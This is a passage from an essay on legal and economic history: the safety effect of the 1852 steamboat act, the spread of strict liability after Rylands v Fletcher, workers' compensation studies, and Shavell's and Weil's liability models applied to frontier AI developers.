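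The explosions killed an average of roughly twelve people each in both the eight years before the act and the eight years after. As far as these simple totals show, the act saved lives by preventing explosions, rather than by making them easier to survive.

Langlois and colleagues also used a Poisson model, which suits counts of events. In the printed results, explosions fell by 80 percent and deaths by 66 percent. The two columns look transposed, because 47 explosions are too few to give an estimate as precise as the one printed for explosions. With the columns swapped, the results nearly match those of the first model.

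They then projected the explosion rate forward from the years before the act. These are the results per billion person-miles:

| Year | Actual | Projected without the act |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 2.18 | 9.50 |
| 1854 | 4.76 | 8.12 |
| 1855 | 2.89 | 7.50 |
| 1856 | 1.27 | 6.36 |
| 1857 | 1.42 | 5.73 |
| 1858 | 1.80 | 5.58 |
| 1859 | 2.56 | 4.90 |
| 1860 | 2.16 | 3.73 |

Given the traffic in those years, the projection implies about 131 explosions instead of 47. At twelve deaths each, the difference is about a thousand lives. The gap narrows over time because the projected rate keeps falling and the actual rate does not. If the projection is right, the act mostly made an improvement happen sooner than it would have otherwise.

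### How well the finding holds up

The 1852 result comes from 36 yearly observations, only eight of them after the act took effect. A model with a time trend and two other variables can fit so few points in several ways, and Langlois and colleagues describe their paper as a first draft. Its arithmetic needs checking too. They used a Chow test, which asks whether separate equations for the years before and after a break fit much better than one equation for the whole period. The statistic is

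F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) ÷ (N − 2k)],

where S is the sum of squared errors for the whole period, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the earlier and later years, k is the number of coefficients and N is the number of years. The paper's figures are 7.936, 4.61, 0.50, 4 and 36. They give an F of about 3.9, not the 5.31 it prints. This still exceeds the critical value of 2.71, so the conclusion survives the mistake. But the later equation fits four coefficients to just nine years, and I'd expect almost any such equation to fit well.

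Langlois and colleagues ran a more useful check by testing other years as if the law had changed then. They found no significant break in 1848 or 1850. They found smaller, weaker breaks in 1854 and 1856, as one would expect if the real change came just before. But the estimate for 1850 is about half the size of the one for 1852, so some improvement may have begun before the law changed.

Boats were already getting safer before 1852, which is the main reason given for caution about the act's effect, but most of that improvement came before 1840. Between 1839–44 and 1845–52, explosions per person-mile fell only slightly, and explosions per ton of steamboat rose a little. In the projection without the act, the explosion rate falls by about 12 percent a year after 1852, much faster than it fell in the previous decade. The projection therefore probably overstates how safe boats would have become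 without the act, and so understates the act's effect.

Better equipment is the most plausible rival explanation. Doctor pumps spread in the years just before 1852. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850, when makers found a glass that steam did not cloud, and boilermakers were replacing cast-iron boiler ends with stronger wrought iron. These changes must have helped, but owners adopted them boat by boat, which would normally lower the explosion rate gradually, and it dropped in a single year. The act also made some of the equipment compulsory. Inventors took out about thirty patents for steam gauges in the 1850s, after almost none before, and Langlois and colleagues accept that the act sped up their use.

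Ownership was becoming more concentrated too. Single owners held 17 percent of boats in 1840 and 27 percent in 1860, while the share with five or more owners fell from about 32 to 14 percent. This could have made boats safer, because a sole owner keeps the whole benefit of supervising the crew. Without figures between 1840 and 1860, it is unclear whether the change came before or after the act, but ownership is unlikely to have shifted enough in one winter to explain the improvement in 1853.

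Federal research on explosions probably had its largest effect through the 1852 act, which let inspectors insist on what the research had recommended. The Franklin Institute finished its experiments in 1836, but the explosion rate barely moved between 1839 and 1852, even after the patent commissioner's report of 1849. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the research may have done more for safety than regulation did, which is hard to accept without qualification given this timing.

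Denault, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier used much the same figures to reach a different conclusion. According to Bernhardt, Denault's 1993 thesis could not show that the inspection service had reduced deaths and injuries, and attributed most of the improvement to better knowledge of boiler materials. The result changed within a year, which is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages. But the size and timing of the drop are visible without a model, and the 1852 act explains them better than anything else that happened at the time.

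### Inspection or liability

The presumption of negligence cannot explain the drop. Langlois and colleagues write that the 1852 act removed it, which would have given owners less reason to be careful. Later judges held that it survived, in which case it did not change. It also had no measurable effect when Congress introduced it in 1838, although the explosion figures vary too much to rule out a small one.

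The presumption may even have done some harm. Burke's informants told him that it amounted to absolute liability and had driven "many worthy and enterprizing" owners out of the business, leaving it to less responsible ones. Owners with a fortune to lose had more reason to leave than those who owned only a boat. But these complaints came from a trade that disliked the law, and so few victims sued that the presumption is unlikely to have ruined many owners.

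The effect of the 1852 liability clauses is harder to separate from that of inspection, because both began at the same time. Owners might have become more careful because passengers could now sue over any breach of the act. Still, the explosion rate fell in the first year, before passengers could have won many cases, and owners had seen for fourteen years how rarely anyone sued. An inspector who could keep a boat at the dock was a more immediate threat. The breach clause also depended on the safety rules that the inspectors enforced.

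The new criminal penalties for overloading a safety valve or letting the water run low also started at the same time. A comparison with exempt boats would help separate these effects. Towboats and freight boats were exempt from most of the new act but remained under the old presumption, so if their explosion rate fell just as much, inspection deserves less credit. Langlois and colleagues do not count these boats separately.

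It is also unclear which part of inspection did the most good. Langlois and colleagues single out the hydrostatic test. It would have caught thin plates and bad repairs, but it could not stop an engineer from letting the water run low. Many crews also ran their boilers above the tested pressure. The rules on pumps and engineer licensing dealt more directly with explosions at landings, and may have mattered at least as much.

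### The dispute over the Evans safety guard

The Treasury, which paid the inspectors, also tried to stop engineers from endangering their boilers. It chose the safety guard that Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, perfected in 1850. The guard contained an alloy that melted at a set temperature, warning the engineer that the boiler was too hot. Steam gets hotter as its pressure rises, so an alloy with the right melting point could also detect excess pressure. Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain who had watched the *Knoxville* explode, said he would willingly stand over any set of boilers fitted with the guard.

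The 1852 act required alloys that would melt and let steam escape, but did not name Evans's guard. Treasury officials promoted the guard anyway as protection against careless engineers, and by 1855 hundreds of boats had one. Engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances". They disliked losing control of their machinery, especially the reserve power they relied on in swift currents. The guard also needed an alloy that melted at exactly the right temperature, which was hard to make. James Booth, a chemist working for the Treasury, began experimenting with the alloy in 1854 and was still producing it four years later.

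Bernhardt concludes that the guard apparently did not work well. Engineers began to resist it openly in 1859, and by the early 1860s the inspectors, many of whom had been practical engineers, had quietly stopped insisting on the guard. It cannot explain the drop in explosions in 1853, because most boats did not have one yet. Officials had better results by requiring something engineers could use, such as a pump that worked at the dock, than by trying to take decisions away from them.

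### The *Sultana* and the central service

On 27 April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis. The boat was carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Lindsey's comparison of early safety laws, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), puts the dead at over 1,700. That is about three times as many as died in all the western boiler explosions from 1853 to 1860. A low average rate of explosions therefore did not rule out a single disaster on this scale.

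The last boilermaker to see the *Sultana*'s damaged boiler at first refused to patch it without a more extensive repair, then gave in to pressure from the crew. Corruption in the contracts for carrying soldiers encouraged overloading, and people ignored warnings that the boat was too full. The 1852 act already dealt with much of this. It required engineers to report defects and empowered inspectors to order repairs, but the *Sultana* still left the dock.

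Lindsey blames the lack of a central authority, which let local inspectors apply the rules as strictly or as loosely as they liked. The Secretary of the Treasury could remove a negligent local inspector but had no general power to direct the service. In 1871, Congress created the post of supervising inspector-general to run the service under the Secretary. According to *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, the part of the federal statutes that later contained these rules, he presided over the board of supervising inspectors, received the inspectors' reports and examined their accounts.

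Central control could make inspectors in different ports apply the same standard. It was less likely to prevent another *Sultana*, because a yearly test cannot cover a patch that the crew adds afterwards, and an official in Washington would not have seen the overcrowding. The 1871 act addressed the problem more directly by extending licensing to masters and chief mates, so the person who decided whether to leave the dock could now lose a licence. Langlois and colleagues' figures stop in 1860, so they cannot show whether either change made boats safer.

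## How strict liability developed and what it did to accident rates

The steamboat acts made owners liable regardless of care only when the commander of a river boat overruled a warning from the pilot or engineer. English judges laid down a much broader rule in the 1860s, in a dispute over a reservoir. American judges argued about that rule for decades, and two of the early cases involved boilers.

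### A reservoir above a coal mine

John Rylands needed more water for his steam-powered textile mill, so he hired a contractor to build a reservoir. Five old mine shafts, full of soil and rubbish, lay under the site. The contractor and the engineer seem to have noticed the shafts but didn't take enough care over them. In 1860 the water broke through, ran along disused tunnels and flooded a working coal mine. Its owner, Thomas Fletcher, had to abandon it for good.

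Rylands did not know the shafts were there. Shugerman (2000) points out in *The Floodgates of Strict Liability* that English law also did not make him liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. The first court found no negligence, trespass or nuisance and ruled against Fletcher, but the appeal judges unanimously reversed the decision. Justice Blackburn wrote that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The owner could avoid paying by showing that the victim was at fault, or perhaps that the escape was an act of God, but not by showing that he had been careful. Blackburn reasoned that the neighbour had done nothing wrong and would not have been harmed if the owner had not put the water there.

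In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords upheld this rule, but Lord Chancellor Cairns tied it to a "non-natural use" of land. Rylands had to pay because he had collected the water on the site for his own purposes. Fletcher would have had no claim if the water had gathered there naturally and drained into the mine.

### Why the boiler owners won

A steam boiler seems to fit Blackburn's rule at least as well as a reservoir does. The leading American boiler case, *Losee v. Buchanan*, began at a paper mill in Schuylerville, New York. According to an early decision in the suit by the New York Supreme Court, the mill cooked straw in a very large rotating iron boiler, which exploded and landed on the property of a neighbour, Harvey Losee. The boiler's head had a "cold shut", a flaw where the iron had not fused properly. An earlier cold shut had already given way, and the boiler leaked.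 The company's engineer had responded by lowering the steam pressure from 120 to 110 pounds.

The jury found the paper company negligent but cleared Coe Buchanan and Daniel Bullard, two directors who managed it. Shugerman is therefore not quite right to describe the explosion as one without any negligence by the owner. Losee had won against the company but also wanted damages from the two directors, which required a rule that did not depend on fault. A lower court rejected such a rule but ordered a new trial because of alleged errors in the jury instructions. Buchanan and Bullard appealed that order and won.

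In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), Judge Earl refused to adopt strict liability. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," he wrote, and people who live near them have to accept some accidental damage. He thought these neighbors were already compensated by "the general good" that industry produces and by their right to build the same things on their own land. He also thought strict liability for property damage would be inconsistent with the law on personal injury. A driver who accidentally hit a pedestrian paid only if he had been careless, so it would be odd for the law to protect buildings better than people.

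The obvious objection to Earl's argument is that everyone shares the benefits of industry, while Losee bore the damage from the boiler. If the paper is worth more than it costs to make, including damage from boiler explosions, the mill can pay its neighbours and still make a profit. If it isn't, the mill may not be serving the general good. The right to install a boiler was also worth little to a neighbour who didn't want one. Earl's comparison with road traffic is also weak, because drivers expose each other to similar risks, whereas Losee exposed the mill to no comparable risk. His argument works better for an industry that, unlike a paper mill, cannot charge for much of the good it does. A railway that raises the value of every farm near it might close if it had to pay for every accident, even though the region was better off with it.

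Chief Justice Beasley reached the same result in New Jersey for different reasons in *Marshall v. Welwood* (1876). The trial judge had told the jury that the owner of a burst boiler was liable whether or not he had been careless. Beasley admitted that the English rule would cover the case, because steam is as likely to escape from a boiler as water from a reservoir, but he thought the rule was wrong. Blackburn had based it largely on the old law of straying cattle, and Beasley pointed out that a cattle owner paid for the grass his animals ate but not for a person hurt by a normally tame one. He saw this as a special farming custom, not a principle covering every kind of harm. If the same engine had exploded while pulling a train, the injured passengers would have had to prove negligence, and he saw no reason for a stricter rule on private land.

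Beasley's main worry was that the owner would become an insurer against hidden flaws that no reasonable test could find. But the owner, unlike the neighbour, chose the boiler and its maker, which is a reason to make him pay for such flaws even if that can seem unfair. Once judges presumed negligence from an explosion, as Judge Wallace did in *Rose*, the people left without a remedy were mainly those harmed by a boiler whose owner could prove due care.

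### Blasting and explosives

New York judges had already accepted liability without fault for blasting. In *Hay v. Cohoes Company* (1849), a company digging a canal blew up rock with gunpowder, and fragments hit a nearby house. The company had to pay even though nobody alleged carelessness. Earl kept this rule because the damage was the "necessary consequence" of what the company was doing, as if its workers had thrown the rocks by hand. *Losee v. Saratoga Paper Co*, another opinion from the Schuylerville dispute, gives the similar reason that a blaster, unlike a boiler owner, intends the explosion.

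The distinction between blasting and boilers is blurred, because a blaster doesn't want to hit the house and a boiler owner knows that some boilers explode. The main difference is probably how often each activity does damage. Flying rock is an ordinary result of blasting near houses, whereas most boilers never explode. New York's highest court extended the blasting rule to people in *Sullivan v. Dunham* (1900), after part of a tree stump killed a woman on a public road. But until *Spano v. Perini* (1969), a New York homeowner whose walls cracked from vibration rather than debris still had to prove negligence.

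Courts were more cautious about imposing strict liability when explosives went off by accident. In April 1866 a package of nitroglycerine exploded in San Francisco while the express company Wells Fargo was handling it, and badly damaged several buildings. The US Supreme Court judged the company by the care an ordinarily prudent person would have taken. In *Actiesselskabet Ingrid v. Central R* (1914), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to impose strict liability for an explosion involving three railway cars of dynamite in Jersey City. Judges treated carrying dangerous goods as a lawful service that somebody had to provide.

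### The states that accepted *Rylands*

Shugerman reviewed the state cases and found that American courts had widely accepted *Rylands*, though for most of the twentieth century legal scholars thought the courts had rejected it. Massachusetts accepted the rule within two months of the House of Lords decision, and Minnesota followed in 1872. New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey then rejected it, and Pennsylvania, which had at first approved it, rejected it in 1886, partly to protect its coal industry. By the early 1910s, fifteen states and the District of Columbia had clearly accepted it, nine more were leaning that way, five were undecided, and only three had consistently refused.

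Shugerman attributes the change to a series of floods, above all the one at Johnstown, Pennsylvania, in 1889, when a poorly built dam gave way at a lake owned by a club of wealthy men and killed about 2,000 people. Within two months an influential law journal was urging courts to adopt *Rylands*, and during the 1890s New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania all reversed their positions. Growing cities and hostility to big business may have helped, but they fit the timing less well. Congress had also acted in response to a disaster after the *Moselle* explosion.

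This history covers what judges said the law was. Shugerman counts a state as accepting the *Rylands* rule if its courts cited it with approval and didn't later cast doubt on it, so the count doesn't measure how often owners paid. Federal judges mostly ignored *Rylands*.

### The present tests

Modern American judges usually start from the Restatements of Torts when they decide whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous". The Restatements are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it, but courts often do.

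The Second Restatement, in a volume of 1977, lists six factors for the judge to weigh together. Blasting in a town is a useful example for all of them:

- **Degree of risk.** The activity must carry a high risk of some harm to people or property. Blasting near houses does, because rock may fly and foundations may crack.
- **Size of the harm.** The harm that results is likely to be great. A falling rock can kill.
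- **What care can achieve.** Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. If a careful blaster could prevent all damage, a negligence rule would be enough.
- **Common usage.** The less common the activity, the stronger the case for strict liability. Few townspeople blast, but most of them drive.
- **Location.** The activity is out of place where it happens. The same charge in a desert might not qualify.
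- **Value to the community.** The dangers outweigh the benefits. This factor gives some weight to Earl's argument, because a town that depends on a quarry may be expected to tolerate more from it.

No single factor settles the matter, and a judge can find an activity abnormally dangerous when some of them point the other way.

The Third Restatement, in a volume published in 2010, sets only two requirements for strict liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Location and value to the community are no longer separate factors. An activity can be in common usage even if few people carry it out. The Institute's comments treat sending electricity through power lines as common, although only a few companies do it, because the lines run through nearly every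 community.

Losee would probably have lost under either test. By 1873, boilers were common in mill towns, and most well-maintained ones didn't explode. Someone suing over a steamboat explosion on the Ohio in 1838 would have faced the same difficulty.

Even when an activity qualifies, strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. If a truck carrying dynamite runs over a pedestrian without exploding, the pedestrian has to prove negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports that courts are reluctant to extend the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and that they usually won't hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this ground once a dangerous object has left its control.

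### Workers' compensation as a test of paying without fault

These cases are weak evidence of whether strict liability made anyone more careful, because few people sued over reservoirs or blasting and nobody kept accident rates for them. Workers' compensation is much better evidence. Between 1911 and 1921, forty-three states passed laws that made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. In return, workers gave up the right to sue. *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health* (Leeth, 2012) describes this as strict liability, though the laws capped what employers owed.

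Before workers' compensation laws, injured workers had to prove negligence and then overcome three defences: that another employee had caused the accident, that the danger was a normal part of the job, or that the worker was partly to blame. Families of workers who died received about half a year's earnings on average, counting those who got nothing (Fishback and Kantor, 2000, *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*). Under the new laws, most states' death benefits were worth between two and eight years' earnings. In New Jersey in 1911, the family of an average worker received payments worth about $1,840. Wisconsin employers paid injured workers about 25 cents for every $100 of wages in 1906, and 82 cents in 1913, when compensation was in force. Unlike the steamboat acts, these laws greatly increased what employers paid for accidents, so if liability ever changes employers'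 behaviour, it should have done so here.

In 1976, James Chelius published the best-known study of factories. He used death certificates from 26 states for 1900 to 1940 and counted deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles. Of these deaths, 87 percent happened at work. He compared each state's death rate with the national rate, to remove changes that affected the whole country, and controlled for state safety regulations. Deaths fell after states introduced workers' compensation. They also fell under employers' liability laws, which still required the employer to be at fault but weakened the three defences.

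This result is not very secure. Chelius divided deaths by the size of the whole labour force, which is a poor measure of the hours people spent near dangerous machines. In 1992 Buffum reanalysed the same deaths with more control variables. Buffum reproduced the fall using Chelius's equations, but in other versions of the analysis it was smaller and could have been due to chance. Buffum also found that railway accidents fell after a federal law weakened two of the employers' defences.

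In coal mining, by contrast, death rates were higher under the new laws. Price Fishback studied the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, strikes and the number of days worked. He found death rates 28 percent higher under workers' compensation and 20 percent higher under employers' liability laws. Buffum found increases of 19 and 25 percent in a separately assembled sample. The coal figures are better than the factory figures because federal agencies recorded the hours and days miners worked. Better reporting of deaths could explain some of the increase, but mine deaths were hard to hide even before the new laws.

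In both industries, deaths moved in the same direction under employers' liability laws as under workers' compensation. The amount employers expected to pay may therefore have mattered more than whether a worker had to prove fault.

Later studies are also mixed. Chelius's *The Control of Industrial Accidents* (1974) compared injury rates in 2,627 factories across 13 states in 1967. Injuries were more common where employers bore a larger share of the cost. State safety standards had no measurable effect, except perhaps in the largest tenth of factories. But most of these injuries were not fatal, and workers may risk a nonfatal injury more readily than death, or report more injuries when compensation is higher.

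In *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (1989), Moore and Viscusi estimated that workplace fatality rates would rise by more than 20 percent without workers' compensation. They used a 1982 household survey and new federal figures on deaths at work. Every state had a programme by then, so they had to extrapolate from the effects of higher and lower benefits to a workplace with none. Their estimate is therefore less certain than a comparison of states before and after a change in the law.

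### Why factories and mines differed

Mine owners had less control over the danger. Miners worked in small groups in remote rooms and were paid by the ton. A miner who finished loading a car before setting new props risked a roof fall. Under the old law he had a strong reason to set the props first, since an injury that was partly his own fault would probably bring him no compensation. Under workers' compensation he could load faster and still count on some payment if the roof fell and injured him. No miner wanted to die for the money, but only about one accident in fifty to a hundred was fatal, so he would probably survive an accident and be compensated.

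Factory owners could fit machines with guards that protected workers whether or not they were paying attention. Supervision also took less time in factories. Fishback and Kantor estimate that a factory foreman could see sixty workers in two hours, while a mine foreman needed a whole day.

The benefits were too small to make up for this. Fishback's 20 percent increase amounts to one extra death a year for every 965 miners. At New Jersey's rates, that death cost an employer about $1,840. Checking on 965 miners once a day would have taken sixteen more foremen, who would have cost over $12,000 a year at the national average wage of $14.83 a week, so paying for the death was cheaper. Claims for broken bones would narrow the gap but probably not close it, and a miner could still skip a prop after the foreman had left.

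Most employers also paid through an insurer, so their incentive to invest in safety depended on how the insurer set the premium. Insurers in the 1910s and 1920s started from national accident rates for each industry and adjusted them for each state's benefits. They also adjusted for each firm's inspections and past claims, but less accurately. A mine that was charged an average premium gained little from being safer than average. In Fishback's earlier version of the coal study, deaths rose by 20 to 23 percent in states with a public insurance fund, but the increase was smaller and not statistically significant in states without one. Private insurers may have been better at charging dangerous mines more, although the two groups of states could have differed in other ways.

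When premiums do depend on risk, employers can lower them without making anyone safer. *The Wages of Irregular Tasks* (Makowsky and Bacon, 2023) examines federal investigations of accidents in which workers were doing tasks outside their official jobs. When states raised compensation benefits, the extra pay for risking death in such tasks went up. Makowsky and Bacon take this as evidence that firms widely classify workers under safer jobs than the ones they do. This lowers premiums but leaves the work just as dangerous.

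### Accidents too rare to count

The evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that making companies pay without proof of fault can reduce deaths when they control the danger, can reduce it cheaply, and pay less if they do. If the people at risk also control the danger, some of the benefit disappears, and in coal mining all of it did. This problem is smaller for bystanders such as Losee, who could not have made the boiler safer by being more careful or more dangerous by being insured.

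Even without liability, an employer with a dangerous workplace may have a reason to improve safety, because it may have to pay higher wages to attract workers. In coal mining, Fishback and Kantor found that hourly pay fell by about 1.7 cents for each extra cent of expected benefits, roughly what those benefits cost the employer in insurance, so miners apparently paid for their own compensation through lower wages. A mill doesn't pay wages to bystanders such as its neighbours, so liability to them might change its behaviour more than liability to workers changed an employer's.

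None of these studies can establish how strict liability affects rare disasters. For every thousand workers, American manufacturing had roughly two deaths a year and about 120 injuries that kept someone off work beyond the waiting period. A large employer and its insurer could therefore see within a few years whether a new guard was working. But if ten plants each have a 1 percent chance of a disaster every year, there is a 37 percent chance that they will get through a decade without one. If a new liability rule halves the risk, that chance rises to 61 percent. A decade without a disaster would be unsurprising either way, so neither an insurer nor an economist could tell from the record whether the rule had worked.

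Workers' compensation payments were also small enough for employers to insure against and pay. New Jersey's law capped the payments for a death at $3,000, apart from funeral costs. Even at that rate, compensation for the people killed at Johnstown in a single afternoon would have totaled about $6 million. Employers who spent more on safety under workers' compensation wanted to avoid bills they expected to pay, but a company facing a disaster larger than its assets would not expect to pay most of the bill.

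## How liability changes what a company spends on safety

Disasters are too rare for accident records to show how strict liability affects them, so the argument that it would make frontier developers more careful rests mainly on economic theory. Much of that theory comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, starts with a company that chooses how much to spend on precautions, x. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as the company spends more, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm H to other people. The total cost to society is

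x + p(x)H,

and the best amount to spend, x*, makes this sum as small as possible. At x*, one more dollar of precautions would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

### Precautions under each rule

A company with no liability pays for its safety spending, x, but not for the harm an accident does to outsiders, H. It therefore spends only what protects its own property or keeps its customers. Under strict liability, its expected cost is x + p(x)H, where p(x) is the probability of an accident. Society's expected cost is the same, so the spending that minimizes it, x*, also minimizes the company's.

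Suppose courts apply a negligence rule that requires a company to spend x* on safety. If it does, it pays x* and owes nothing after an accident. If it spends a smaller amount x, its expected cost is x + p(x)H. This can't be lower than x* + p(x*)H, so it exceeds x*. Meeting the standard is cheaper, so the company spends x* under negligence too.

If courts make no mistakes and companies can pay for the harm they cause, strict liability and negligence lead to the same precautions. But strict liability requires much less information, because the court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it also has to work out what the company did, what it should have done, and how far each precaution would have lowered the risk. If the court sets the standard of care too low, companies will meet it and do no more. If companies can't predict the standard, Shavell shows that they may spend more than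 the optimal level, x*, because a little extra care could free them from liability altogether.

Nobody has a reliable list of the right precautions for frontier AI. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that even the leading developers don't know how to build safe systems. He thinks the main advantage of liability is that the government doesn't have to know either, because liability leaves the developers to find out, and they employ most of the people who could.

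Some precautions also leave no trace that a court could examine, such as how often a driver checks the mirror (Shavell's example) or how closely a steamboat engineer watched the boiler's water level. At a frontier developer, a court could count the safety tests but would struggle to tell how hard the staff had looked for a dangerous result. A negligence standard cannot cover precautions that a court cannot observe, so it gives companies no legal reason to take them. Strict liability does give them a reason, because they pay for the harm they cause regardless of which precautions a court can observe.

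### How much of the activity goes ahead

Strict liability and negligence also have different effects on how often people do something dangerous. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, imagines careful drivers who still hit a pedestrian now and then. Under negligence they owe nothing for those accidents, so they will drive even when the risk to pedestrians outweighs the pleasure of the trip. If they drive taxis, competition keeps fares too low to cover the cost of the accidents, and people take too many rides.

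In the invented steamboat example, letting the steam down costs the owner $10 a landing. Suppose it cuts the chance of an explosion to 1 in 50,000. The remaining risk costs the owner 40 cents on average and other people $3.60. Under negligence, an owner who lets the steam down owes nothing if the boiler bursts anyway, so he will stop for any business worth more than $10.40 to him. Under strict liability he also pays for other people's losses, so he bears the stop's full cost of $14. He will therefore make a stop worth $12 to him under negligence but skip it under strict liability.

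A frontier developer's choices include how many powerful models to release and how much to let them do unsupervised. Courts judging negligence normally ask how carefully a company carried out an activity, but rarely whether it should have done less of it, which Shavell attributes to the difficulty of working out the right amount. If some danger remains however careful the developer is, strict liability, unlike negligence, adds the cost of that danger to the product's price.

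Strict liability can also discourage too much activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer, two economists, consider innovations that are worth more to society than to the firms that make them. A firm that pays for all the harm but can't charge for all the good will innovate too little. This argument is the best version of Judge Earl's defence of factories in *Losee v. Buchanan*. How far it applies to frontier AI depends on how large the benefits developers give away are compared with the risks they impose, and nobody has good figures for either.

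Liability adds least to a company's safety spending when the victims are well-informed customers, because they will already pay less for a dangerous product. Steamboat passengers were partly in that position. People whose computers an AI agent breaks into may never have dealt with the developer, in which case they can't respond to the danger by paying it less.

### When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

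All of this assumes the company can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, drops that assumption. To someone with $30,000, a judgment for $100,000 is no worse than one for $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm, and spend too little on its safety, because the company can't lose more than it has.

In an invented example, a frontier developer is strictly liable for a disaster that would do $1 trillion of harm. The company has $200 billion in assets that victims could recover, and it can spend nothing, $1 billion or $3 billion on precautions.

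| Spending on precautions | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Society's total cost | Company's expected damages | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $10bn | $10bn | $2bn | $2bn |
| $1bn | 0.4% | $4bn | $5bn | $0.8bn | $1.8bn |
| $3bn | 0.1% | $1bn | $4bn | $0.2bn | $3.2bn |

The company does best by spending $1 billion on safety, although $3 billion would be best for society. Spending the extra $2 billion would prevent $3 billion of expected harm, but it would save the company only $600 million in expected damages, because the company would not have to pay for four-fifths of the harm.

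With these figures, a company under strict liability would spend nothing on safety if it had less than about $167 billion. It would need about $667 billion before spending $3 billion became the cheapest choice. Under negligence, with $3 billion as the required standard, $500 billion would be enough, because meeting the standard frees the company from liability, whereas extra care under strict liability only makes it less likely that the company will have to pay. This result is awkward for supporters of strict liability, because a company that can pay for much of a disaster but not all of it may be more careful under negligence, provided the court knows what to require.

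The example may make the largest developers look more reckless than they would be. Owners weigh everything they stand to lose, and some frontier developers have stock-market values above $667 billion. A disaster would destroy much of that value even if nobody sued. But a high valuation doesn't help with larger harms. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, according to AXRP, so killing a million people would be a $10 trillion harm. Society would then want far more than $3 billion spent on safety, but the owners would have no more to lose than before. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a company already facing bankruptcy has "no further reason to care" about doing more damage.

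Shavell considers several remedies. The law could require insurance or a minimum level of assets, threaten managers with prison, or make parent companies pay. Making parent companies pay helps only if they have their own money and some control over the risk. Another option is a tax equal to the expected harm. In the example, the tax would be $10 billion, $4 billion or $1 billion, depending on the precautions, and the company could afford any of them. It would then choose to spend $3 billion on precautions. But somebody has to estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong.

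### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes charging companies for the risk of a disaster before one happens, by adding punitive damages to compensation in smaller cases. Economists already accept punitive damages as a way to make up for harms that never lead to a lawsuit. If a company pays for only one in four of the harms it causes, Shavell would have it pay four times the harm each time it is held liable. Weil extends the idea to harm that has not happened. When an AI system does damage that the company can pay for, and the same failure could have been much worse, the court would add a charge for the risk of the worse outcome.

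Suppose the developer in the example might also cause a $10 billion accident, which is about the most that current insurance policies will cover, according to Weil. The accident would have the same underlying cause as the disaster, so the same precautions make both less likely. The table shows the developer's total cost, including its expected damages for the disaster.

| Spending on precautions | Chance of a $10bn accident | Company's total cost if it pays compensation only | Company's total cost if it pays six times the harm |
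|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $2.5bn | $5.0bn |
| $1bn | 3% | $2.1bn | $3.6bn |
| $3bn | 0.5% | $3.25bn | $3.5bn |

If the company owes only compensation, it still spends $1 billion on safety. When the court awards m times the harm, the company's cost in billions of dollars is 1.8 + 0.3m if it spends $1 billion and 3.2 + 0.05m if it spends $3 billion. Spending $3 billion becomes cheaper once m exceeds 5.6. The company would then owe about $56 billion for an accident that does $10 billion of harm, and it could pay that.

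An award of 5.6 times the harm leads the company to take the right precautions, but it would still pay less than the harm it expects to cause. Charging it for all of that harm requires a larger award. If the company spends $1 billion on safety, there is still a 0.4 percent chance of a disaster that would leave $800 billion unpaid, or $3.2 billion on average. A smaller accident has a 3 percent chance of happening, so the punitive part of the award for one would have to be $3.2 billion ÷ 0.03, or about $107 billion. Awards calculated this way make the company's costs equal society's at every level of spending, so it has the right incentives when deciding how careful to be and whether to build the model at all.

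### Objections to Weil's remedy

American courts couldn't simply start awarding punitive damages this way. Weil told AXRP that they currently require malice or recklessness, and his proposal would apply them without either. The Constitution's due process clause also limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit ratio will satisfy it. In the example, the smallest award that corrects the company's precautions has a ratio of 4.6 to 1. Charging for all the expected harm would require a ratio of nearly 11 to 1 for a company that spent $1 billion, and 16 to 1 at the other two spending levels.

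A jury would also have to estimate damages for a disaster that didn't happen. Weil expects each side to bring experts, and thinks it is enough for juries to be roughly right on average. But errors don't cancel out once awards approach what a company owns. The company saves the full difference when a jury guesses too low, but can't pay more than it owns when a jury guesses too high, so its expected payments are too low.

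Punitive damages can themselves be too large to collect. Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. The expected deaths are 100 from the first risk and about 8,000 from extinction. At $10 million a life, the total is $81 billion, nearly all of it from the extinction risk, whose probability no one can measure. If the developer had a 5 percent chance of causing an accident small enough to sue over, the award in that case would have to be about $1.6 trillion.

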